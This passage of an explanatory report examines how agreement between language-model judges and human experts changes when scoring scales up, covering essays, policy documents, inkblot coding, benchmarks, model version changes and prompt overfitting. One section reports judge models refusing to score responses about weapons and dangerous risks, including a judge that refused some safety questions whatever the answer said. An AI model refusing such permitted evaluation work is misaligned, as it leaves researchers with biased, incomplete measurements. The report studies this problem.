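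The researchers used three public collections with 39,697 essays in all. One has 24,728 essays by American school students, each with an overall score from 1 to 6. The other two contain essays by people learning English, scored from 1 to 5 on separate criteria such as cohesion, vocabulary and grammar. Five openly available models, three from Meta's Llama 3.1 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, scored every essay twice, once with a short prompt that only named the criteria and once with the full rubric. Neither prompt included scored examples. The researchers compared the models' scores with the human reference score that came with each essay.

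Llama 3.1 70B, the best model, reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.60 on overall scores with the full rubric, and those scores averaged only 0.05 points below the human ones. It did worse on separate criteria, where the full rubric usually lowered agreement. Its scores for grammar and for conventions, such as spelling and punctuation, were about a full point below the human scores. The weakest models were much further off. With the short prompt, GPT-OSS 120B had a kappa of 0.12 on overall scores and marked essays almost 1.5 points below the human scores.

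To find the smallest sample needed to detect a bias, the researchers began with five essays and calculated the average difference between model and human scores. They drew 10,000 new samples from those five, with replacement, and used the spread of the averages as a 95% interval, a method called the bootstrap. If the interval included zero, they added five more essays and repeated the process until it no longer did.

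The table shows some of their results for Llama 3.1 70B. Each collection has two parts, so each row has two minimum sample sizes. The last column is a rough check using the formula n = (1.96s/b)², where b is the bias and s is the standard deviation of the differences, calculated from the published kappas, biases and score spreads.

| Score and prompt | Kappa | Average difference | Smallest sample found | Sample by formula |
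|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, full rubric | 0.60 | −0.05 | 515 and 1,460 | about 1,130 |
| Overall, short prompt | 0.53 | −0.39 | 20 and 20 | 16 |
| Cohesion, short prompt | 0.57 | −0.12 | 70 and 85 | 85 |
| Conventions, short prompt | 0.22 | −1.05 | 5 and 5 | 2 |
| Grammar, short prompt | 0.20 | −1.04 | 5 and 5 | 2 |

The formula explains most of the spread, because halving the bias quadruples the number of essays needed to detect it. A one-point bias is obvious within a few essays, while a bias of a twentieth of a point takes more than a thousand to detect.

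The study covers 200 combinations of model, criterion, prompt and part of a collection. The median minimum number of essays needed to detect a bias was 5 in both collections of learners' essays and 10 for the overall scores. In two combinations, the interval for the average bias still included zero after every available essay was used. One was Llama 3.1 70B's score for content with the full rubric, which had 6,508 essays. This is a good result for the model, because an average bias too small to detect in that many essays is also too small to matter much. The overall score needed 1,460 essays because its bias was also small, so that number is not a recommended sample size.

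The minimum of five is more doubtful, because it was the smallest number the procedure could return and the bootstrap works poorly with so few essays. If all five differences have the same sign, so does every average drawn from them, and the interval has to exclude zero. For an unbiased model whose errors are equally likely to be harsh or lenient, that happens by chance one time in 16, which is more often than a 95% interval should allow. Each added batch creates another opportunity for the interval to exclude zero by chance. In simulations of small evaluations, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found bootstrap intervals too narrow in nearly every setting and advises strongly against them for fewer than 100 items. The paper's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15.

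The model's harshness on grammar is still real, because it is an average over 6,482 essays. But five essays are enough to show only that such a bias exists, and they reveal little about its size. With the spread in this study, an estimate from five essays would be uncertain by more than half a point in either direction. Reducing that uncertainty to a tenth of a point would take about 150 essays. A school would need the larger sample to correct the model's grammar scores by adding a fixed amount.

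The larger collections also showed a pattern that could easily go unnoticed in twenty essays. Human overall scores correlated with essay length at 0.71, and Llama's at only 0.47. Kucia and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model followed the rubric more closely and the human raters rewarded length. That is plausible, but longer essays may also be better, and the data cannot separate the two explanations.

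The exact figures apply to these five models, all well behind the best now available. The study also has just one reference score per essay, so it cannot show how much two teachers would have differed on the same essays.

### Thirty comparisons of AI safety initiatives

AI policy research has no dataset close in size to 39,697 scored essays. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) comes close to the kind of scoring a policy institute might want to automate. The three researchers, from the Japan AI Safety Institute, paired a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute with each of nine other documents, including an American action plan, a South Korean law and a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Five language models rated how similar the two documents in each pair were on 15 topics, such as red-teaming, data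 quality and international cooperation, from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

Each model scored 135 items across nine pairs. Three AI safety researchers checked two of the pairs, or 30 items, and the models' scores differed from theirs by an average of 1 to 2 points. Semitsu and colleagues conclude that the method is suitable for drafting comparisons that people then review, but not for scoring without review.

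The conclusion is sensible, but 30 items are weaker evidence for it than they seem. They come from only two pairs of documents, each matching the same British document with one from the White House. With 15 topics per pair and a within-pair correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 5.2, so the 30 scores carry about as much information as six independent ones. If the absolute differences have a standard deviation of one point, their average is uncertain by about 0.8 points in either direction.

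That matters because the experts' own published scores differ by an average of 0.8 points, not far below the 1-point gap between the experts and the closest models. The check gives good reason to think that the worst of the five models disagreed with the experts more than the experts disagreed with one another, but it doesn't settle whether the best model did. The experts also saw the machine-written summaries and comparisons before scoring, which may have drawn their judgements towards the models'.

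An average absolute difference also doesn't show the direction of the errors. In the essay study, Llama's grammar scores were off by 1.06 points on average, and the average signed difference was −1.04, so nearly all the error was in one direction. A difference of 1 to 2 points between policy scores could be just as consistent, in which case a simple correction would remove most of it. It could equally be scatter, which no correction would fix. Thirty items are enough for a first indication of which it is, and publishing the signed differences would have taken no extra work.

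### Why totals agree better than single scores

Users of a scoring exercise often care less about single scores than about totals and rankings. These tend to agree better, because some of the errors in the single scores cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the improvement:

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Here r is the reliability of a single score, and R is the reliability of a total or average over k scores. Reliability is the share of variation that reflects real differences between items. If r is 0.4, real differences account for 40% of the variation in a single score and error accounts for 60%. Averaging scores on ten criteria keeps the real variance at 0.40 and divides the error variance by ten, to 0.06, so R is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.06), or 0.87. The same arithmetic applies to the correlation between a model's totals and an assessor's.

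Scoring each tool on ten criteria is much more useful for comparing the tools' risk than for estimating how often a model matches experts across all tools. A risky tool tends to get high scores on several criteria, which makes it stand out from the others. The extra criteria add little to the estimate of agreement because mismatches cluster on certain tools.

The formula assumes that errors on different criteria are independent, but a model that misreads a document may make related errors on all ten. If a third of the error variance in the example were shared across criteria, averaging ten criteria would give a reliability of 0.63 instead of 0.87, and even a thousand criteria could not raise it above 0.67.

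In the essay study, systematic bias carried over into the averages. In one collection of learners' essays, Llama with the short prompt scored all six criteria lower than the human experts did, by an average of between 0.12 points for cohesion and 1.05 for conventions. As a result, an essay's average over the criteria was 0.66 points too low.

Bias that favours some items over others distorts even rankings, and a larger set can then do harm. Suppose two groups of policies are equally good, but the documents in one group are longer and a model gives them 2 extra points on a scale of 0 to 100. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10, the 95% interval for the difference is about −2 to 6 with 50 policies per group. That interval includes zero, so a careful analyst would draw no conclusion. With 1,000 policies per group, the interval is about 1.1 to 2.9, and the analyst would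 confidently report a difference in quality that does not exist.

Good agreement with experts in the pilot set does little to prevent false findings. Arawjo simulated studies that run standard statistical tests on a model's scores and found that, on five-point scales, the risk of a false finding was highest when weighted kappa or ICC was around 0.80 to 0.90. The risk returned to normal only above 0.99. A likely reason is that when a model has little random error, even a small bias can easily produce a statistically significant result where there is no real difference. On yes-or-no scores, higher kappa reduced the risk but did not remove it.

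### Inkblots, one at a time and in total

The Rorschach task, a clinical test, shows how large the gap between single scores and totals can be. A patient looks at ten inkblots and describes what each might be, and assessors code every response. One code, morbid content, marks images of damage or sadness, such as a butterfly with a broken wing. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment*, Pimentel and Meyer (2026) had GPT-4.1 Mini apply this code to 2,176 responses from 84 patients in three separate runs.

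For single responses, the kappa between the model and the assessors was 0.72 to 0.74. The model found about 80% of the responses that assessors had coded as morbid, and assessors had coded about 70% of the responses it flagged as morbid. For the number of morbid responses per patient, the ICC was 0.94 to 0.95. When the model misses one morbid response and wrongly flags another from the same patient, the two errors cancel out in that patient's total.

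Agreement on patients' totals can be predicted from the agreement on single responses, a kappa of 0.73, and the spread of the totals. Patients averaged 26 responses, of which 2.4 were morbid. If every response had the same 9% chance of being morbid, the totals would have a variance of about 2.2. The actual variance was 8.8, four times as large, because patients differed both in how many responses they gave and in how morbid these were. Disagreements about single responses add up like the chance variation, not like the real differences between patients, so the predicted agreement on totals is 1 − (1 − 0.73)/4, or 0.93. That is close to the observed figure, which suggests that the model's errors were mostly unrelated from one response to the next. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the same kappa and 26 responses per patient gives 0.99, which is too high because kappa here measures agreement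 about which responses are morbid, and much of that has no bearing on which patients have more of them.

The model gave the code slightly more often than the assessors did, so its average total was higher, at 2.63 to 2.71 depending on the run, compared with 2.40 for the assessors. A difference that small hardly affects the ICC when patients vary as much as these did.

The model compares well with human coders on total scores but not on single responses. Pimentel and Meyer cite earlier research in which experienced coders reached a kappa of 0.90 with one another on single responses, well above the model's. For totals, the studies they cite report ICCs between assessors of 0.78 to 0.95, and the model's is at the upper end of that range. A psychologist could reasonably accept the model's total but should check the coding of a particular response before discussing it with the patient. The result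 covers a single code with fairly clear rules, and the patients came from one hospital service and were chosen because they had approached the Rorschach and a questionnaire in a similar way.

### Seventeen averages, 222 questions

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote the benchmark's 236 questions about language and literature. Seventeen language models answered them, and human experts scored the answers from 0 to 2. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, also acted as an automated judge on 222 of the questions.

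The correlation between the human and automated scores was 0.979 for the models' averages and 0.619 for single questions. The two sets of averages put 132 of the 136 pairs of models in the same order, but about a fifth of the scores on single questions differed by a point or more, on a scale that spans only two points. Sol was stricter than the humans, awarding 33% of the available marks compared with their 40%, but it was strict with nearly every model, so the ranking barely changed.

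Foster and colleagues acknowledge that the humans and Sol scored different answers, which seriously limits the comparison. The humans scored each model's answer to the original question, while Sol scored answers to as many as ten reworded versions, and the researchers averaged those scores. A model may well answer a reworded question better or worse, so some of the disagreement on single questions comes from the answers rather than the judging. Agreement on identical answers could be higher than 0.619, though it is impossible to tell from these data how much higher. The humans also knew which model had written each answer, and the records given to Sol included the models' names.

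The correlation of 0.979 is calculated from 17 pairs of averages, so it is less precise than one might expect from the thousands of scores behind it. Its 95% interval is about 0.94 to 0.99. Human scorers gave the models between 3% and 72% of the available marks, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. Ranking several models of similar quality would be a harder test.

A second automated judge, the much smaller Qwen3 14B, scored the same reworded answers as Sol. Its overall average of 41.5% was closer to the humans' 39.7% than Sol's was, so comparing averages alone would have favoured Qwen. But Qwen ranked GPT-OSS 120B second of the seventeen models, while Sol and the humans both ranked it eleventh. Qwen had scored more than 2,000 responses from that model, too many for chance to explain the result. It scored some models more generously than others, and scoring more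 answers would have made the wrong ranking look more certain.

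## Why can agreement itself rise or fall when scoring is extended to many items?

A larger set gives a more precise estimate of agreement only if agreement stays the same throughout, and often it doesn't. A project that grows from 50 items to 5,000 tends to include kinds of items that weren't in the first 50. It may also take long enough for the provider to replace the model or for some of the experts to leave. Agreement can then change for reasons that have little to do with the number of items.

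### The later items are different

Pilot sets often consist of clear cases, which are convenient for testing a prompt and training assessors. They also make agreement look better than it will be later, because the ICC is higher when the items vary more, even if the errors stay the same size. The table assumes an error variance of 0.25, so scores are typically off by half a point.

| Variance between items | Error variance | ICC |
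|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A model's ICC could be 0.89 on a mixture of excellent and terrible essays but only 0.50 on middling ones, even if its errors were no larger. Middling essays are probably also harder to score, so the actual drop could be greater.

A project can estimate this effect before the experts score anything more. If T is the total variance of the scores in a set, error makes up 1 − ICC of it. With errors of the same size in both sets:

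ICC_full = 1 − (1 − ICC_pilot) × T_pilot / T_full

The model's own scores on the full set give a rough value for T_full. T falls from 2.25 in the first row of the table to 0.5 in the last, so the formula gives an ICC of 1 − 0.11 × 4.5, or 0.50. If experts then score some of the new items and the ICC is only 0.30, the narrower spread cannot explain the whole drop.

Percent agreement and kappa can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* used a language model to extract facts about 1,196 AI systems from the papers that introduced them, and manually reviewed 72 notable ones. About 35% of the notable systems had documented safeguards, compared with 3.2% of all systems. Suppose an extraction model finds 90% of the real safeguards and wrongly reports one for 2% of the systems without any. On the notable systems, it would agree with a perfect annotator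 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. With the same error rates on the full database, agreement would rise to 98% and kappa would fall to 0.71.

Some items are also harder than others. In *Auto-Features* (2026), which describes a dataset of car features, a language model and human annotators decided which proposed links to accept for each of 1,301 records. They made exactly the same choice on 82.3% of the records with no accepted links and 74.2% of those with one. Agreement dropped to 34.1% for records with two or three links and 13.8% for those with four or more. Records with at most one accepted link made up 78% of the set, and overall agreement was 67%. If they made up half of a later batch, overall agreement would fall to about 52%, even if the model handled each kind of record as before.

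Experts have trouble with hard items too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where several language models agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models did not. A fall in agreement between model and experts is therefore much less worrying if agreement among the experts fell by a similar amount. The result also suggests that running several models and seeing where they differ is an easy way to find hard items in a large set. This will miss any items on which the models all make the same mistake.

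### The prompt fits the pilot set too well

Researchers usually revise a prompt until the model's scores match the experts' reasonably well on the items they are testing. Some of the improvement is real, but some comes from fitting the prompt's wording to the quirks of those items.

Suppose a team tries ten prompts, each of which would match the experts on 80% of items in the long run. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the ten will typically reach about 89% by luck on a pilot set of 50 items, and about 83% on 500 items. Different prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same items, which makes the inflation smaller. But any part of the pilot result that was due to luck will disappear when the team applies the winning prompt to new items.

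*Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) describes a fairly typical procedure. The researchers refined a prompt on 230 utterances from ten tutoring sessions until its average kappa with human labels reached 0.86. Two people then reviewed every label the model had assigned, confirming or replacing each one. The final prompt had average kappas of 0.79 to 0.84 with these reviewed labels on the dimensions used in the analysis. The team dropped rare or unreliable codes and applied the prompt to 1,260 sessions.

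Reviewing every label was careful, and dropping codes that the model could not apply was sensible. But agreement on the full corpus could easily be lower than the reported kappas, because reviewers who see a proposed label may be inclined to accept it, and the kappas cover only the codes that were kept. Having people label a few dozen new sessions without seeing the model's answers would have measured any difference.

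*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports a check on a representative sample, which is more likely to have a similar mix of items to the full set. Three experts reviewed 25 of 626 records of AI agents at work. They agreed with the model's annotations 95.7% of the time and with one another 92.6% of the time. Agreement with the model could be lower on the other 601 records if the same 25 were also used to improve the prompt.

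The standard protection is to develop the prompt on one set of items and measure agreement on another. Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, did this with aspiring school principals' answers to questions about hiring teachers, using 25% of the answers to develop the prompts and the rest for testing.

### The model or the procedure changes

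A new model version can change scores far more than running the old version again. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, and rate them from 1 to 4. On 183 randomly chosen papers, the share rated 3 or 4 was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6, released seven months earlier. The share fell by 53 points between two versions of Gemini, tested on 60 papers. When Guo ran the same version twice on a sample of 24 papers, at most five crossed the line between 2 and 3.

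Human reviewers gave a 3 or 4 in 31% of their reviews of that smaller sample. Opus 4.6 did so for 82% of the papers and Opus 5.5 for 12%, so the update made the model harsher than the human reviewers when it had been more lenient. The ranking of papers changed less. On another 57 papers, the two versions' estimates of how each paper compared with other submissions had a correlation of 0.73, although the shares they rated 3 or 4 differed by 44 points. Some updates have a smaller effect. In five of Guo's eleven comparisons between consecutive generations, the share changed by no more than 12 points.

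Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found the same kind of instability in essay marking. All five version changes altered how harshly the model marked, by up to 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Four of the five also changed its agreement with human scores. A school that switched versions between two year groups could see a large drop in writing scores caused only by the switch.

The same model can score an item differently when the prompt is reworded. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 models the same items under two differently worded instructions that asked for the same judgement. On all four tasks, the models agreed with themselves less across the two wordings than across identical requests. The effect was largest for rating summaries from 1 to 5, about three times as large as on the next task. Even tidying up a prompt between the pilot and the main run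 can therefore change the scores, especially on a graded scale.

Projects also change the layout of their prompts to save money. A pilot might give the model one item and one criterion at a time, while the main run puts many in each prompt. When a model scores several criteria together, its general impression of an essay can influence each score, which researchers call a halo effect. Sunkavalli found that asking for each criterion separately halved this effect. When a prompt contains several items, the model may also score an item by comparison with its neighbours or give its score to another. Rubin and Grissom checked whether models scored responses that did not exist and found only one case, so such outright confusion may be rare. Subtler effects are harder to notice because the output looks normal.

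### The assessors change

Experts who score hundreds of items get tired, and their standards can drift. Rubin and Grissom point out that keeping scorers consistent takes continuous recalibration, which is often impractical. If assessors become half a point stricter over several months, their agreement with an unchanged model can fall, or it can rise if the model was stricter than they were at the start. In LLM-assisted scoring, tired assessors may accept more of the model's proposals without much thought, which raises agreement but makes the scores worse.

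Large projects also tend to have fewer assessors for each item. Three experts might score every item in a pilot, while the main set gets one. If V is the variance between items, V_m the model's error variance and V_a the error variance of one assessor, the expected correlation between the model and the average of k assessors is:

r = V / √[(V + V_m)(V + V_a/k)]

If V is 1, V_m is 0.25 and V_a is 0.5, the correlation is 0.83 with three assessors and 0.73 with one. The correlation is lower with one assessor because the scores the model is compared with are noisier, not because the model is worse.

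The human-human baseline is also hard to interpret when few items are double-scored. In *Auto-Features*, the model re-annotated 1,301 records, but only 108 of them had annotations from two people. Exact agreement was 67.2% between model and human and 52.5% between humans. If those 108 records were harder than the rest, that would explain some of the gap. *Auto-Features* claims only that the model is as reliable as one more human annotator.

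### Refusals remove particular items

Some models refuse to score material about weapons or other dangerous subjects. These scores are unlikely to be missing at random, because the content that triggers a refusal often also makes an item high-risk.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, September 2026) rates AI models on four kinds of risk named in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the models' responses, and two people graded a random sample as a check. Sonnet refused to score 12 of the sampled responses.

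| Risk category | Responses sampled | Scored by Sonnet | Kappa, humans and Sonnet | Kappa, humans and GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 15 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Cyber offence | 25 | 25 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Loss of control | 5 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Manipulation | 50 | 49 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| All | 95 | 83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Ten of the 12 missing scores are in the first category, which has only 15 of the 95 responses. If refusals were random, the chance of ten or more landing there would be less than one in 50 million. Sonnet's kappa of 1.00 in that category looks better than GPT's 0.84, but it covers only the five responses that Sonnet graded. If Sonnet had graded all 15, its agreement could have been anywhere from 33% to 100%. Readers can't see this problem in the overall kappas of 0.79 and 0.78, so it helps that Emmerson and colleagues also reported the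 refusals and the number of responses in each category.

Gaps like this can be easy to miss. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a paper on a Portuguese language model, reports that the Claude model used as a judge refused to score two of six safety questions, whatever the answer said. The scoring software had been averaging the other four without any warning. The revised report shows how many items were scored and how many were refused.

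Filling the gaps with old scores also hides them. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a content filter blocked 3 of 1,498 items when the researchers rescored them under stricter instructions, and they kept the original scores for those three. Three items make no practical difference, but doing this for many refusals would make a model look more stable than it is.

Refusals could seriously distort measured agreement in an index of dangerous tools. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tools deserve a red rating, and the model declines to score 60 of those and 9 of the rest. The share that deserve red drops from 10% of all tools to 4.3% of those scored, so good agreement on the scored tools is weak evidence of agreement on the tools that matter most. A pilot on harmless software would not have revealed this problem. It is sensible to count refusals as a separate result and send those tools to an expert first.

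### A fall from 0.75 to −0.05

Agreement can also collapse when a project removes the support that made the pilot work. *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, presented in April 2026, tested GPT-4o on middle and high school students' written evaluations of scientific evidence. The researchers gave the model a rubric and examples with scores, and used a procedure to make its answers more consistent. Over three batches scored interactively, kappa was 0.731 to 0.754, close to the agreement between human scorers. It fell to −0.051 when the researchers removed both human oversight and the context in the prompts.

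Either change could have caused the fall. Without context, the model may have lacked information about what the students were responding to or what counted as a good answer under the rubric. Nobody would have corrected its mistakes without oversight. If people had been correcting scores during the first three batches, the earlier kappas partly measured those corrections rather than the model's own scoring.

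The loss of context seems more likely to be the main cause, because a model with a clear rubric and examples should do better than chance. But a simple fault, such as matching scores to the wrong students, would also bring kappa close to zero, and a person watching the process would probably have noticed it. The researchers removed context and oversight together, so the result can't show which was the main cause. To find out, they would need to remove only the context in one run and only the oversight in another.

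The collapse matters for large sets because close oversight is one of the first things project teams give up when they have thousands of items to score, but it is not evidence that size alone lowers agreement.

### Has anyone compared the same model and experts at both sizes?

No published study appears to have had the same model and the same experts score a small set of items and then a much larger set of new ones, with everything else held fixed. Rubin and Grissom come closest. They had 188 written answers, about 141 of them in the test set, and asked how many of those a person would need to score to estimate agreement. For each sample size, they drew 50 random samples and averaged the ICCs between model and human scores. Depending on the type of criterion, samples of 6% to 15% of the test set were enough to bring the average within 10% of the ICC for the whole set. For a set of interview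 answers, the range was 6% to 26%.

This suggests that agreement stays about the same on average when only the number of items changes. It is less reassuring for a project with only one small sample, because averaging 50 samples hides how much they differ. If the true ICC is 0.80, a single sample of 14 answers (10% of the test set) could easily give a value anywhere from 0.50 to 0.93. The small samples also came from the same pool as the full set, with the same scorers and model versions, so the exercise could not reveal any of the changes that make scaling up risky.

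Biological AI tools would suit a proper test, but no such test seems to exist yet. RAND's description of how a language model will screen tools for its Observatory includes no results on how well the model agrees with experts. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has surveyed 480 biological AI models, and Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, rate the maturity of a small selection of them. Those ratings are the researchers' own expert assessment, which they call "indicative rather than definitive", and there are no language model ratings to compare them with.

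Epoch AI may already have some of the necessary data. Its researchers checked and corrected the extracted facts for the 72 notable systems, so counting the corrections would show how often the model was right about those systems. The other 1,124 entries relied on AI annotation, apart from a manual check of every entry that reported a safeguard. That check catches false reports of safeguards but not safeguards the model missed. Reviewing a random hundred of the remaining entries would show whether the model is as accurate on obscure systems as on well-known ones.

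### How to separate the causes

A staged design can separate most of these causes if the project plans it before scoring begins. Suppose a team has 1,000 tools to rate. It shuffles the list, uses the first 50 to develop the prompt, and then keeps the prompt, the model version, the settings and the number of tools and criteria per request constant. The model scores the remaining tools in batches of 100. Two experts independently score the first few batches without seeing the model's scores. Because the order is random, the mix of tools differs between batches only by chance. A lasting change in agreement must come from the model, the assessors or the procedure.

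Every batch also includes the same 20 to 30 anchor items. These should cover the whole scale and include some that the model might refuse. The model and the assessors rescore them each time, ideally without the assessors knowing which items are repeats.

| What happens | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Agreement drops after the 50 development tools, then stays level | The prompt fits those tools too well |
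| The model's anchor scores shift and the assessors' do not | A new model version or a changed request |
| The assessors' anchor scores shift and the model's do not | Fatigue, drift or new staff |
| Anchor scores hold steady, but agreement is lower on newly released tools | Different items |
| Missing scores cluster in one category | Refusals |

The number of anchors determines how small a shift the team can detect. If s is the standard deviation of the changes when a model scores the same items again, and d is the average shift, the team needs about 7.8 × (s/d)² anchors for an 80% chance of detecting the shift. If s is half a point, they need 22 anchors to detect a shift of 0.3 points and almost 200 to detect a shift of 0.1. In Sunkavalli's study, 20 anchor essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100. Comparing agreement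 rates between batches is less sensitive. If the model matches the experts on 90 of 100 tools in one batch and 80 of 100 in the next, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 20 percentage points.

When a new version changes the anchor scores, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends adjusting the scores only if they have all moved together. If the items have changed order, the team should score everything again with the new version. If the new version no longer separates good items from bad ones, the team should not use it.

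Keeping the old version is simpler, but a provider can withdraw it. Sunkavalli lost access to one model after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. A team that downloads an open model can keep using the same version, which may be worth a small loss in quality for a project that will run for years.

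## On which criteria and scale points do models and experts differ most?

Studies that report agreement for each criterion tend to find low agreement between models and experts on matters of professional judgement, such as a study's importance or soundness, where experts also disagree with one another. Agreement can be just as low on facts that appear in the text, such as a drug dose, probably because the written criterion leaves out something that experts take for granted.

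### Six domains and 1,423 articles

Aldalou, Brooks and colleagues (2026) compared model and human scores by criterion in *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies*. They had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 1,423 articles with the Medical Education Research Study Quality Instrument (MERSQI), a checklist that awards up to 3 points in each of six domains. The human scores came from earlier systematic reviews. For 97% of the articles, two reviewers had scored independently and then agreed on a result. All three models received the text of each article and the same prompt, without scored examples.

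The ICC between model and human scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.81, depending on the domain and the model.

| Domain | What it asks | Agreement | Who scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | Was there a comparison group, and random assignment? | High | Little difference |
| Type of data | Did participants assess themselves, or did researchers measure something objective? | High | Little difference |
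| Outcomes | Did the study measure satisfaction, knowledge, behaviour or patients' health? | Between | Little difference |
| Sampling | How many institutions took part, and what share of people responded? | Low | Humans |
| Validity evidence | Does the article report evidence that its test or questionnaire measures what it should? | Low | Models |
| Data analysis | Does the analysis suit the data, and does it go beyond description? | Low | Little difference |

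Sampling does not fit the simple expectation, because counting institutions and finding a response rate takes little professional judgement. A likely explanation is that many articles never state the rate. The checklist gives 1.5 points for a rate above 75% but only 0.5 if the article does not report one. A reviewer who reads that 38 of 40 students finished a course may work out the rate and award 1.5, while a model that finds no stated rate awards 0.5. This would explain why reviewers scored sampling higher than models did, although Aldalou and colleagues did not test it.

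The gap was largest on validity evidence. The published effect sizes imply that models scored higher than humans there by an average of at least 1.25 times the standard deviation of the differences, while humans scored higher on sampling by at least 0.4 times. The checklist gives one point each for reported evidence on a test's internal structure, its content and its relationship to other measures, but a reviewer has to decide what counts as evidence. A model may give credit because an article calls its questionnaire "validated", whereas a trained reviewer would want to see the supporting data.

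Low agreement on data analysis may result from a narrow spread of scores, which keeps the ICC low even when errors are small. *Establishing the effectiveness of technology-enabled dementia education for health and social care*, a systematic review that used the same checklist, gave every study full marks for an appropriate analysis and nearly every study full marks for its complexity. The standard deviation was 0.2, compared with 0.9 for type of data. If scores for the 1,423 articles are spread as narrowly, the low ICC is weak evidence about whether models can judge statistics.

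Most of these differences don't show in the total scores. GPT-5's average total was close to the humans' (11.65 and 11.79 out of 18) because its high scores for validity evidence roughly offset its low scores for sampling. The ICC for totals was 0.65 to 0.69 for the three models. Judging by the published averages and spreads, though, GPT-5's total for a single article could easily be 3 points too high or too low. Aldalou and colleagues sensibly recommend looking at domain scores as well as totals.

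*Assessing changes in the quality of quantitative health educations research* cites earlier work in which human reviewers' ICCs with one another ranged from 0.72 to 0.98 across the six domains. The models' agreement falls within that range in their best domain and far below it in their worst.

### Do explicit cues produce agreement?

A study of medical chatbots seems to support the simple expectation more strongly. In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5 look for six kinds of risky statement in 1,200 chatbot answers to patients' questions and rate their severity from 0 to 5. Clinicians had not yet rated the answers, so the alphas below measure only how well the three models agreed with one another.

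| Category | What the answer does | Alpha for severity |
|---|---|---|
| Dosage | Gives the patient a specific dose or frequency | 0.71 |
| Urgency | Says how soon to seek care, or that it can wait | 0.66 |
| Contraindication | Warns against combining two named drugs | 0.62 |
| Treatment directive | Tells the patient to start, stop or change a treatment | 0.53 |
| Overconfident assertion | Makes a definite medical claim with no hedging nearby | 0.31 |
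| High-alert medication | Gives advice or a warning about a drug from a list of especially risky ones | 0.19 |

Doshi's explanation is that the wording gives explicit cues for the first four categories, while the last two require clinical judgement. This is doubtful because the instructions included word lists for those two, and a simple program could do much of the checking against them. For high-alert medication, the models received a list of drugs such as warfarin and insulin. For overconfident assertions, they received a list of hedging words such as "may" and "consult", and the category applied only if none of them appeared in the same sentence or an adjacent one.

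The exceptions probably caused more disagreement than the medical content. A listed drug counts if the answer gives a dose or an instruction, but not if it only explains what the drug does, such as that warfarin is a blood thinner, and many sentences fall between the two. If few answers mention such drugs, the low base rate would reduce alpha further.

The models also differed in how strict they were. On the same 200 answers from one chatbot, Gemini's average severity score for overconfidence was 0.27, Claude's was 0.75 and GPT-4o mini's was 1.07. Differences this large lower alpha even if the models rank the answers similarly.

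*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) provides somewhat better support for the role of explicit cues. Six models judged chatbot answers in English and five translations. For advice in regulated fields such as finance, their verdicts changed least between languages on whether the answer included an explanation or warnings, and most on whether it was culturally sensitive. But this study has no expert ratings either.

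### Where human reviewers disagree too

*Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* (Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom, 2026) compared three models with 14 senior researchers on 160 research conference abstracts from a children's hospital. Two researchers scored each abstract, and all three models scored every abstract with the same rubric. The first three columns of figures are intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) with the human reviewers.

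| Criterion | ChatGPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Models with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Clarity | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Research objective | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Overall impression | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Potential for engagement | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Impact | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| General applicability | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

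As expected, all three models came closest to the reviewers on whether an abstract describes its results clearly, and ChatGPT and Claude were furthest from them on engagement, impact and applicability. The models agreed with one another better on impact than on clarity, so random variation in their scores is not the main reason for this pattern.

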